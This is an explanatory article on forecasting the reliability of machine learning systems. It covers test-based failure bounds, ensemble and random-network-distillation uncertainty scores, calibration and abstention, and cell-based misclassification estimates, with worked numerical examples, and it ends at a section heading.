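# Uncertainty-based reliability estimation for machine learning systems beyond reinforcement learning

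## What a reliability forecast is and what it assumes about the system

A reliability forecast estimates in advance how often a trained machine learning system will succeed in use, or how likely it is to succeed on a particular input. The simplest method is to run the system repeatedly, count the failures, and infer the failure rate to expect. This requires many runs when failures are rare, and the estimate is misleading when conditions in use differ from those in the test. Researchers have therefore added methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several models trained for the same task.

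Researchers developed or refined a number of these methods on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to control something. Such agents are convenient to study because their designers usually freeze them before testing and often place them in a simulated world that a few numbers can describe. Photographs, weather and conversation are much harder to describe this way.

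### Agents, supervised models and generative models

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In supervised learning, the training data include the right answers. For example, people label photographs from a road camera "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model then labels new photographs. A model that picks a category is called a classifier, while one that outputs a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, is called a regression model.

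In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time and learns from rewards instead of from examples of correct actions. At each step, the environment is in some state. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) studies controllers in a simulated landing task whose state consists of six numbers: horizontal position, altitude, two speeds, the pitch angle and the rate of change of pitch. The agent chooses an action, here a thrust and a control-surface setting, and receives a reward, a number that designers make higher for stable flight and lower for a crash. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The goal of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole rollout, which is one complete run from a starting state to the end.

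An agent can earn high reward without being reliable, because reward accumulates over the run, while success depends on whether the run met its requirements. Jiang and Yang found unsafe touchdowns even among rollouts with comparatively high reward. Unlike a classifier's labels, an agent's actions also affect the inputs it receives next, so a robot that makes a bad turn can end up in a situation it never saw in training.

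Generative models learn the patterns in data and produce new samples of the same kind. A language model produces text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a list of weighted options, so the same question can get different answers. Other generative models produce possible weather for next week or sequences of movements for a robot arm. The categories overlap, and a product may contain several of them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) stress in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system in use includes its data, software, tools, stored memory and human overseers as well as the model, and that any of these can cause a failure.

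### Reliability over a deployment and at one input

Write s(x) for the probability that a system succeeds on input x. For a classifier that always gives the same photograph the same label, s(x) is either 0 or 1. For a controller landing in gusty wind it can be anything in between, since the same starting state may end well or badly. The operating distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and engineers also call it the operational profile. Reliability is the average of s(x) over that distribution:

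R = the sum, over all inputs x, of (how often x occurs in use) × s(x)

Jiang and Yang define the capability of a landing controller as its success rate at each operating condition, averaged over the conditions. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) averages failure rates in the same way.

A system's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose the road-camera classifier is right on 99% of daytime photographs and 80% of night photographs, and that 90% of the photographs in use are taken in daytime. Its reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 97.1%. If the camera is moved to a street where half the photographs are taken at night, reliability drops to 89.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

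A forecast for the whole deployment, such as the 97.1%, helps someone decide whether to install the camera, but it doesn't help them judge whether the system will fail on a particular photograph. That requires an uncertainty score, a number computed for one input that should be higher when failure is more likely. The score doesn't have to be a probability and can be a distance from the training data, as long as failures rank near the top.

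### What testing alone can prove

Even a test with no failures leaves some uncertainty about the system's failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

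Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30 and credited it to Hanley. A surgeon with 100 operations and no serious complication can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but not a lower one. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculating that a tester needs 299 harmless responses in a row to bring the chance of missing a true harm rate of 1% below 5%.

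Random testing is impractical for rare catastrophes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Showing that accidents are rare enough would take at least 100 million miles of random testing, and by the 3/n rule about 300 million miles without such an accident.

Most tests do turn up failures, and the same reasoning extends to them. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934, is the failure rate at which seeing so few failures would have been improbable. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, built an acceptance test on it for buyers who receive a policy from a vendor and cannot look inside. One of their policies drove a simulated car that had to complete a task without running up too much safety cost, a count of unsafe behaviour. In 10,000 rollouts it failed 460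 times, or 4.6%. The limit was 5%, and GS and colleagues rejected the policy, because their upper bound came to 5.10%. (The bound is 5.13% in a part of the study that covers twelve test settings instead of nine.)

The result here depended heavily on the definition of failure. The car failed its task in 1.64% of runs and exceeded its safety budget in 3.00%. Either rate alone, with its bound, would have passed.

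The result was still close. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence in all nine noise settings at once, so they divided the permitted 10% chance of error by nine. For the noise-free setting alone, the same 460 failures give a 90% bound of about 4.9%, and the car would have passed. It did pass with moderate random noise added to its actions, where it had 444 failures, but chance could easily explain the difference between 444 and 460. A buyer should treat such a verdict as "near the limit" and run more tests if the decision matters.

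To certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence in a single setting, GS and colleagues need 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

Jiang and Yang take a Bayesian approach. They start by treating every success rate as equally plausible, update after each simulated landing, and approve a controller once there is a 0.95 probability that its true success rate is at least 95%. For a controller with 95.7% observed success, that probability was only 0.573, so its testing continues. Another with 99.0% observed success reached 0.9645 and was approved.

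All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. A thousand nearly identical photographs of one street corner carry far less information than a thousand photographs of different streets, but both sets count as a thousand trials in the formula.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A test record gives a system's failure rate, but an operator often wants to know which cases it will fail on. Uncertainty estimates are an attempt to predict this. Some of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. The rest is aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself and would remain. For example, a forecaster who has never seen a particular fair coin tossed may be unsure how often it lands heads. Ten thousand tosses would give a close estimate of that frequency, but the next toss would be just as hard to predict.

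A common way to estimate both is an ensemble, several models trained separately for the same task. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, bring the technique from supervised learning to agents, where each model predicts the future reward of an action. Suppose there are K models, and for a given input model k predicts an average outcome μₖ with a variance σₖ² around it. Call the average of all the μₖ simply μ. Then:

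epistemic uncertainty = (1/K) × the sum of (μₖ − μ)²

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/K) × the sum of σₖ²

In words, the epistemic part is the variance of the members' means, and the aleatoric part is the mean of their variances. Say three models predict tomorrow's temperature as 14, 16 and 18 degrees, each with a variance of 4. Their mean is 16. The epistemic part is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, about 2.7, and the aleatoric part is 4. Together they make 6.7, the variance of the pooled prediction. (Charpentier and colleagues print the aleatoric formula with σₖ instead of its square, in which case the parts no longer add up this way.)

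Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful because they call for different remedies. When epistemic uncertainty is large, an operator can collect more data like the case in question, or hand the case to someone else in the meantime. More data of the same kind will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so if that is large, it makes sense to widen the safety margin or use a better sensor.

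Disagreement is only indirect evidence of ignorance, though. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and an ensemble that agrees on a wrong answer has an epistemic uncertainty near zero. Charpentier and colleagues warn that an ensemble's estimates are not guaranteed to be meaningful on extreme inputs. Those are the inputs for which an operator most wants a warning.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

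Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time (Rabanser et al., 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks successes above failures.

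*Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives formulas for calibration and discrimination, adapted from Rabanser and colleagues. To measure calibration, the tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every success with every failure and counts the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. If ties count as half, a confidence score that can't separate successes from failures gets 0.5 and one that separates them perfectly gets 1.

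Two models can both be perfectly calibrated and get 80 of 100 tasks right, yet give different confidences. Model A gives 80% on every task. Model B gives 95% on 80 of the tasks, of which it gets 76 right, and 20% on the other 20, of which it gets 4 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination (ties count half) | 0.5 | 0.875 |
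| Accuracy after abstaining on 20 tasks | about 80% | 95% |

The last row shows the practical difference. Abstention means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to a person or another system. An operator who lets model B abstain whenever its confidence is 20% keeps 80 tasks and gets 95% accuracy on them. With model A, the operator has no way to choose which tasks to drop, and dropping 20 at random leaves the accuracy at about 80%.

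Model B would have got four of the 20 tasks it abstains on right, so whether abstaining helps depends on who takes over those tasks. A person who gets all 20 right brings the total to 96 out of 100, but one who gets only two right leaves the total lower than if Model B had answered every task itself.

Accuracy on the tasks a system accepts means little without the share of tasks it accepts, since a system could answer one easy question, decline the rest and score 100%. In the acceptance test used by GS and colleagues, an agent could similarly avoid every safety violation by ending each run immediately, so they count the unfinished task as a failure. Pan and colleagues, writing about language models, instead treat abstention as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. The two rules can be used together only if the test separates justified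 abstentions from unnecessary ones.

Model A also becomes miscalibrated when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the same 20 tasks are hard for both models, and that in use half of all tasks are of this hard kind. Model A's success rate falls to 57.5%, but its confidence stays at 80%. Model B assigns hard tasks a separate confidence level, so it remains calibrated as long as each kind of task stays as hard as it was.

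### Correcting a test for a different mix of inputs

A change in the mix of inputs is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or outcomes seen in training or testing and those met in use. For this form there is a standard correction. Importance weighting multiplies each test result by how much commoner its input is in use than it was in the test:

w(x) = (how often x occurs in use) ÷ (how often x occurs in the test)

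The average of the weighted results estimates the success rate in use. Suppose the tester of the road camera took half the test photographs by day and half by night. Accuracy is 99% by day and 80% by night, so the raw test accuracy is 89.5%. In use, 90% of photographs are taken by day, so each daytime result gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each night-time result gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.80 = 97.1%, which is the true accuracy in use.

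Uesato and colleagues create the mismatch on purpose. They start an agent more often from conditions where failure looks likely, so that they see more failures per run, and then use the weights to estimate the ordinary failure rate. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can reach every condition in which the agent might fail in use.

When the method fails, it is usually because that condition is not met. If the test contains no photographs taken in fog, there are no fog results to weight, so the estimate will not show that a classifier fails completely in fog. Having only a few examples is nearly as bad. If 10 of the 1,000 test photographs were taken at night but night makes up half of actual use, each of the 10 counts 50 times over, and half of the estimate depends on them. Weighting also cannot help if the inputs themselves have become harder, for instance because the lens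 has got dirty.

### Four assumptions

Most of these calculations rely on the fixed-policy assumption, which is that the system in use behaves by the same rule as the system that was tested. GS and colleagues fixed every policy's parameters before testing, and Jiang and Yang tested frozen copies of their controllers. The success rate of one of those landing controllers rose from 41.3% after a million training steps to 89.8% after two million, so a test of the earlier copy would not have predicted the later copy's reliability. Pan and colleagues hold that test evidence is no longer valid once the model, its tools or the documents it consults change. This is a problem for language model agents that accumulate memory or receive updates after testing.

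Some methods also assume that a tester can divide the state space into a grid and examine each cell. The landing task has six state variables, so dividing each into ten intervals gives a million cells. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in every cell would take 299 failure-free runs per cell, or 299 million in total, which is conceivable in a fast simulator. This approach is not feasible for images, because even a 32 by 32 image with only black and white pixels has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible states, nearly all of them meaningless noise.

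Every forecast for a deployment needs a known operating distribution. In simulations by GS and colleagues, a car had a failure rate of 4.6% under normal conditions. The rate rose to 18.9% after what they class as a mild change to the course layout, and to 74% when they added random noise to the car's sensor readings at an intensity of 5% of each reading's range. An estimate of 4.6% would be accurate under normal conditions but useless under the other two, however many rollouts it was based on.

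Finally, a reliability forecast requires someone to define failure. GS and colleagues varied the safety budget for the same car policy under small disturbances and averaged the upper bound over nine settings. The bound was 46% with a strict budget of 25 points of safety cost, about 5% with 100 points, and about 2% with 250 points. A simulator can count these points, but text is harder to score, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning that led to it was invalid, while a test that checks only final answers would count it as a success.

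## Novelty scores: from a steering agent to supervised networks

It is reasonable to expect a system to fail on an input unlike anything in its training data. A novelty score measures how much an input differs from that data. An operator can compute the score while the system is running because it doesn't require the correct answer for the new input. It is less clear how well novelty predicts failure, since a system can fail on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones correctly.

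Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, tried novelty scores on a small simulated agent. Such an agent gathers its own training data by acting, so it gets plenty of practice wherever its policy leads and little elsewhere. Counting visits to each state would be the simplest way to check where it has practised, but this is hard to apply when states are continuous quantities such as position and speed. The agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, and it isn't obvious how many visits to nearby states would be enough.

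### A moving point and 441 starting positions

The agent is a point mass that must reach a goal at the centre of a flat plane. At each time step it either coasts or pushes with a fixed force in one of eight directions, and drag limits its speed to 5 units per step. Its input is 20 numbers, which give its velocity and its position relative to the goal at the current step and the four before it. The controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each of the nine actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent receives higher rewards near the goal and for moving towards it, and a large penalty for leaving the training area.

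The agent starts each training run at rest, at a random point between 200 and 300 units from the goal. The run ends when the agent gets within 10 units of the goal, leaves a square that extends 400 units from the goal in each direction, or reaches the 240-step limit.

After 20 million training steps, Yoshioka and Hashimoto started the agent from each of the 441 points on a 21 by 21 grid. The points were 70 units apart and extended up to 700 units from the goal along each axis. Only 121 of them lie inside the training square, and 36 lie in the ring where training runs began. The agent reached the goal from everywhere inside the square and failed from outside it. At top speed, it could cover the 990 units from the farthest corner in about 200 steps, so distance alone doesn't explain the failures.

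This makes the task easy for a novelty score, since the unfamiliar region and the region of failure are nearly the same. The grid was also small because only two numbers varied.

### Random network distillation

Yoshioka and Hashimoto began with an existing method, random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, devised to make agents explore. In machine learning, distillation means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Here the network to imitate is random, and its outputs have no meaning. The method has four steps:

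1. Create a neural network g with random parameters and freeze it. For any state x it outputs K numbers, always the same ones for the same state.
2. Create a second network u, also with K outputs, and give it random parameters of its own.
3. Whenever the agent visits a state, adjust u so that its outputs for that state move closer to those of g.
4. To score a new state, measure how badly u imitates g there:

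novelty(x) = (1/K) × the sum of (uᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))² over the K outputs

Training u to imitate g on one state also improves its imitation on similar states, but much less on very different ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained u on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant and varying how many showed the other digit. The more examples of that digit u had trained on, the lower its error was on new images of it. In principle, u could learn to imitate g perfectly on every input, which would make the score useless, but ordinary training did not cause this in their test.

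Burda and colleagues gave the agent an exploration bonus based on the imitation error, so that it would seek out unfamiliar states. They tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. Earlier agents without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half the rooms at best. The best agent with the new bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

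Earlier bonuses rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Having the agent predict the output of a frozen random network solved this problem. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the prediction error contains no randomness of that kind. The method is designed to measure epistemic uncertainty and exclude aleatoric uncertainty.

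### Why the imitation error made a poor reliability score

Yoshioka and Hashimoto applied the method to features, the numbers that one of the controller's later layers computes from the state. They also tried the raw state, but those scores did not match the agent's experience. With features, the scores ranked states roughly correctly, since they were lowest near the goal, where the agent had spent the most time, and rose with distance from it.

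They still rejected the method, partly because an unknown state is not guaranteed to get a high score. Every state is unknown before training, yet the score was already low in some areas. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) add in the journal version, *A Reliability Quantification Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Control*, that the highest score was lower before training than after it, whereas a measure of ignorance should be higher before training. Both networks start from random parameters, so their outputs can happen to be close even in a state on which u has not been trained.

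They also complained that the range of scores depends on those random parameters, so a score of 0.3 might be high for one model and low for another. Burda and colleagues had faced a similar problem. The size of their bonus varied between games and over time, so they rescaled it during training. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the error as a distance with no fixed scale, which shrinks with repeated visits at an undefined rate. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the signal can fade as the second network adapts.

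The range problem is manageable for a single model, because an operator can compute scores on familiar inputs that were not used in training and set an alarm threshold just above most of those scores. The range problem is a bigger obstacle to comparing several models. Chance agreement is harder to correct afterwards, because an operator who sees a low score can't tell whether it results from training or chance.

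### A reference and an evaluator that start out identical

Yoshioka and Hashimoto replaced the random pair with a reference network R and an evaluator network E that begin as exact copies. Their outputs therefore agree in every state before training. The reference stays frozen, while training pushes the evaluator's outputs away from it on states that the agent visits. A large difference is now a sign of experience, whereas in random network distillation it is a sign of novelty. The score is:

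score(s) = |R(s) − E(s)| ÷ (1 + |R(s) − E(s)|)

The score is 0 when the outputs are identical, 0.5 when they differ by 1 and 0.9 when they differ by 9, and it always stays below 1. Yoshioka and Hashimoto call it "reliability", although it measures experience, not the probability of success.

Training on visited states alone would not be enough, because the evaluator could simply drift away from the reference everywhere at once. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore generate random states as well, and on these the training pulls the two networks back together:

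loss = (average score on random states) − (average score on visited states)

A small extra penalty keeps the evaluator's parameters close to those of the reference. The random states also gradually lower the score in states that the controller has stopped visiting, which is appropriate because recent data influence the controller most. The score's formula flattens near 1, so the score falls more slowly in states that the controller has practiced thoroughly.

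The loss also shows what the score measures. Let p(s) be how common state s is among the visited states and q(s) how common it is among the random ones. Each state contributes (q(s) − p(s)) × score(s) to the loss. Ignoring the penalty, an ideal evaluator would give a score near 1 where p(s) > q(s) and a score of 0 where p(s) < q(s). This may be why Yoshioka and Hashimoto saw a clearer boundary between high and low scores than with random network distillation.

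The score therefore also depends on how the random states are generated. This is easy for positions and speeds, but random pixels are nearly always noise, and an evaluator that has only learned to tell photographs from noise might give a high score to any real photograph, familiar or not.

When they repeated the test from 441 positions, the score was high within the range of the training starts. In the 2023 version, the share of runs that reached the goal rose with the score at the starting position, and every run that started with a score above 0.5 succeeded. In the journal version, too, no run that started inside the high-score area failed. That version also extended the method to a controller that can push in any direction instead of only eight. The results were similar, although the edge of the high-score area was less clear for the network that chooses the action.

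So the score discriminated well on this task, but it was not calibrated, since a start with a score just above 0.5 succeeded every time. It also seems to have been overcautious. The high-score area roughly matched the range of starting positions, which ends 300 units from the goal, but the agent had learned to reach the goal from anywhere in a square whose corners are 566 units away.

The score is guaranteed to be zero in unknown states only before training starts, because training on visited states can also change the evaluator's outputs in states the agent has never seen. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that they cannot ensure convergence in every state, and they leave sensor noise and real environments to future work.

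### Switching between controllers

Because the scores share a common scale, an operator can use them to choose between controllers. Yoshioka and Hashimoto trained four controllers, each with starting positions from a different quarter of the ring around the goal. At every time step, all four computed an action and a score, and the agent took the action with the highest score. The agent reached the goal from all starting positions with both types of controller.

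This result is unsurprising because the four controllers had the same design and mirror-image tasks. If two controllers had less in common, a score of 0.7 might not mean the same thing for each, even if both scores ranged from 0 to 1. A single controller trained on the whole ring had already managed the entire training square, so switching fixed a weakness that the experimenters had introduced on purpose. Switching would be more useful where retraining one controller on everything is impractical.

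### Deep ensembles and traffic in both directions

Familiarity is easier to define in supervised learning. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that a classifier's training data are known and fixed. For an agent that learns only from runs of its current policy, the familiar states are a narrow set that changes with the policy. A state the agent saw often early in training can become unfamiliar again because the network has forgotten it.

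In supervised learning, a common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to use a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting parameters. Training makes their outputs similar on the training examples. On inputs very unlike those examples, each network's output still depends heavily on its starting parameters, so the predictions have high variance.

Besides ensembles, Charpentier and colleagues applied three other supervised methods to deep Q-networks, and Bykovets and colleagues did something similar for agents trained with proximal policy optimization, another widely used algorithm. Bykovets and colleagues found a trade-off between reward and detection, because detecting unfamiliar states requires networks that differ from one another, but this type of agent learns best from its own recent runs. The more the networks differ, the less the shared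 runs resemble what any one of them would have done.

Training networks to imitate random ones began with exploring agents and spread to supervised models. In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues fitted random networks with ordinary supervised training. They proved that the resulting uncertainty is never lower than that of a hypothetical Bayesian method and shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

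Random network distillation is attractive because it requires less computation than an ensemble. An ensemble of 15 networks takes about 15 times as much computation as one network. Random network distillation adds two networks to the system, and only one of them needs training.

### When imitation error equals ensemble disagreement

Burda and colleagues had already remarked in 2018 that the imitation error could be seen as an estimate of an ensemble's variance. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved an exact version for an idealised case. Take a distillation pair u and g with K outputs, and an ensemble of K + 1 separate networks f₁, f₂ and so on, whose average prediction for input x is f̄(x). Define:

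A(x) = ½ × (1/K) × the sum of (uᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))² over the K outputs

B(x) = (1/K) × the sum of (fⱼ(x) − f̄(x))² over the K + 1 networks

If the networks are infinitely wide (each layer has infinitely many units), A(x) and B(x) have the same probability distribution. A single distillation pair with 15 outputs is then as informative about x as an ensemble of 16 networks.

The ½ is needed because the imitation error combines the randomness of two networks, u and g, while each ensemble member contributes only its own. The extra ensemble member compensates for estimating the average f̄ from the ensemble itself. B is the usual sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of members. For the earlier temperature predictions of 14, 16 and 18 degrees, B is 4, whereas dividing by the number of members would give about 2.7.

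A particular pair and a particular ensemble will usually give different scores for the same input, but their scores have the same distribution over random initial parameters. Each score is the variance of an infinitely large ensemble multiplied by a random factor, which is a chi-squared variable with K degrees of freedom divided by K.

That factor shows roughly how serious chance agreement is. The score falls below half its average value about 52% of the time with one output, and about 6% of the time with 15, the number Yoshioka and Hashimoto used in their journal version. Their networks did not meet the conditions of the theorem, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that adding outputs would have made the problem less severe.

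The conditions are strict:

- All the networks have the same architecture, and their starting parameters are independent random draws with a particular scaling.
- Training minimises squared error, in infinitely small steps on the whole data set at once, and continues until it converges.
- The data set stays fixed.

The last condition excludes an agent that collects data as it learns, so the theorem suits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning, for which Burda and colleagues invented the method. But the theorem assumes squared error, and most classifiers train on a different loss. It also assumes infinite width, and in that limit a network no longer learns new features from its data. The network's predictions for a new input then depend on a fixed measure of similarity to the training inputs.

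Zanger and colleagues also compared the two scores in networks of finite width, using an ensemble of 512 two-layer networks and one distillation pair with 512 outputs. They used 10 training points and 5,000 test points, each consisting of three random numbers. The gap between the scores shrank sharply as the networks became wider, including at widths used in practice. This supports the theory, but a result from 10 training points is weak evidence about large image classifiers, which do learn features. Zanger and colleagues describe that case as an open question.

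The theorem's formula for the variance does not include the training labels, which also matters for reliability forecasts. Suppose one ensemble learns to estimate the number of pedestrians in photographs from a road camera, and another learns to estimate the air temperature from the same photographs. In the infinite-width limit, the disagreement within each ensemble on a new photograph follows the same distribution, even if one task is far harder. An ensemble's disagreement is therefore a novelty score in that limit. Practical networks learn features that depend on the labels, so a real ensemble may contain task information that a distillation pair working on raw images lacks.

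### Tests on image classifiers

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) make the most direct recent comparison in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*. They used four sets of small greyscale images: handwritten digits, clothing, Japanese characters, and letters in varied typefaces. They trained classifiers on one set, then tested whether each uncertainty score was higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The unfamiliar images came from the other sets or were distorted versions of the originals. The second column below gives the share of pairs, each with one unfamiliar and one familiar image, in which the unfamiliar image scored higher.

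| Method | Unfamiliar image scored higher | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout (one network with random units switched off) | 85.7% | 94.4% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3% | 96.9% |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Random network distillation | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 96.6% | 96.3% |

Random network distillation did about as well as an ensemble of 15, which is consistent with the later theorem. The method in the last row uses a single network to estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble. Its figure rose to 98.6% when Zanger and colleagues also trained it on unlabelled images from the unfamiliar sets, which is possible only if the operator knows roughly what kind of shift to expect.

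These are simple images, and most of the shifts are drastic. Telling a shoe from a handwritten digit is much easier than noticing that a camera lens has become slightly dirty. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) reports that detection was hardest when the unfamiliar photographs looked most like those in the training set.

Ensemble members can also be too similar for their disagreement to be useful. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) found that a single member was, on average, almost as good at detecting unknown services as the whole ensemble. The paper studies internet traffic rather than images, but the problem is general. One reason for it is that members usually share the same training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates uncertainty due to random choices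 during training from uncertainty due to which data happened to be collected. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the random choices, so it can miss the second kind.

To save computation, some developers distil a trained ensemble into one network, which learns to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), that network also learns how much the ensemble's members disagree. Random network distillation is largely unrelated despite the similar name, because its network learns to reproduce meaningless numbers.

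Reducing computation can make the uncertainty estimates worse. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) compares an ensemble with several substitutes that need less computation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.9 percentage points for the ensemble and between 2.1 and 4.2 for the substitutes. On a version of the dataset with 100 classes, the gap was 1.4 points for the ensemble and 13.4 for one of the substitutes.

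Those figures are for familiar kinds of photographs. In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019), a student trained with plain distillation had decent uncertainty estimates on familiar images but was more overconfident than its ensemble on unfamiliar ones. The student in the internet traffic study was the worst of the models compared at detecting unknown services, although its ensemble's members disagreed so little that it had little to learn from.

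### Novelty is not the same as error

A score that detects unfamiliar images may still detect mistakes poorly. When a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe, every possible answer is wrong, so novelty and error coincide. In ordinary use, many unfamiliar inputs have a right answer, and the system may find it. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* therefore tests the detection of misclassified images separately from the detection of unfamiliar ones.

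Suppose a road-camera classifier trained on photographs without snow receives 1,000 new photographs, 100 of which show snow, and a perfect novelty score flags exactly those 100. The classifier gets 9 of the 900 familiar photographs wrong. The table compares a classifier that performs poorly on snow with one that is as accurate on snow as on the familiar photographs.

| | Struggles with snow | Copes with snow |
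|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 900 familiar photographs | 9 | 9 |
| Errors on the 100 snow photographs | 20 | 1 |
| Share of all errors flagged | 69% | 10% |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Discrimination between errors and correct answers | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The novelty score detects novelty perfectly in both columns. In the second, however, it is no better than chance at finding errors, and having a person check every flagged photograph would require 99 unnecessary checks to catch one mistake.

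The 9 errors on familiar photographs go unflagged in both cases. Some may involve a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, which even a well-trained classifier can't identify reliably. Random network distillation leaves out this kind of uncertainty by design. That helps an exploring agent, which should not spend time on random noise, but it hurts a reliability forecast, which has to count errors on ambiguous photographs too.

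Charpentier and colleagues recognise a related tension between wanting agents to cope with new environments and wanting them to flag those environments as new. No agent can cope with every new environment, so they argue that uncertainty should be higher where the agent fails to cope. They test for this by gradually making the environment stranger and tracking reward and uncertainty.

A classifier's operator can run a similar check by sorting a few hundred labelled examples from actual use into groups by novelty score and comparing the groups' error rates. If errors become more common as the score rises, each group's error rate gives a rough failure probability for new inputs with similar scores. If the error rate stays flat, the novelty score can still help choose which photographs to label for the next round of training, but it shouldn't be used to decide which answers to trust.

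## Dividing the input space into cells: image classifiers and robot controllers

Sorting inputs by novelty can put very different photographs in the same group if they are equally unfamiliar. Another approach is to group inputs that resemble each other, measure how often the system fails in each group, and weight each group by how common it is in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) did this for classifiers by dividing the input space into small cells. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to cameras on vehicles. Some of the same researchers later adapted it to reinforcement learning controllers.

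### A weighted sum over cells

Like reliability itself, the probability of misclassification is a weighted average, here taken over cells. Let wᵢ be the share of inputs in use that fall in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from it. Then:

probability of misclassification = the sum of wᵢ × λᵢ over all cells

Suppose three cells cover everything a road camera sees. (Real cells would be far smaller.)

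| Cell | Share of inputs | Misclassification probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Dusk | 25% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| All | 100% | | 3.2% |

The shares and the misclassification probabilities are both estimates, so each product has a variance:

variance = λᵢ² × var(wᵢ) + wᵢ² × var(λᵢ) + var(wᵢ) × var(λᵢ)

The variance of the total is the sum of these over the cells. Under a normal approximation, the 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of that variance. If the tester tried 1,000 inputs per cell and the three shares have standard errors of 2, 2 and 1 percentage points, the square root is 0.42 percentage points and the upper bound is 4.0%. About half of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often it rains heavily.

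The bound is reliable only if those standard errors are accurate. If heavy rain really makes up 10% of inputs and daylight 65%, the misclassification rate is 4.65%, which is above the bound. The formula also treats all the errors as independent, although the shares must add up to 100%, so overestimating one cell's share means underestimating others. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and assume it mainly to keep the mathematics tractable.

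### Cells small enough for one label

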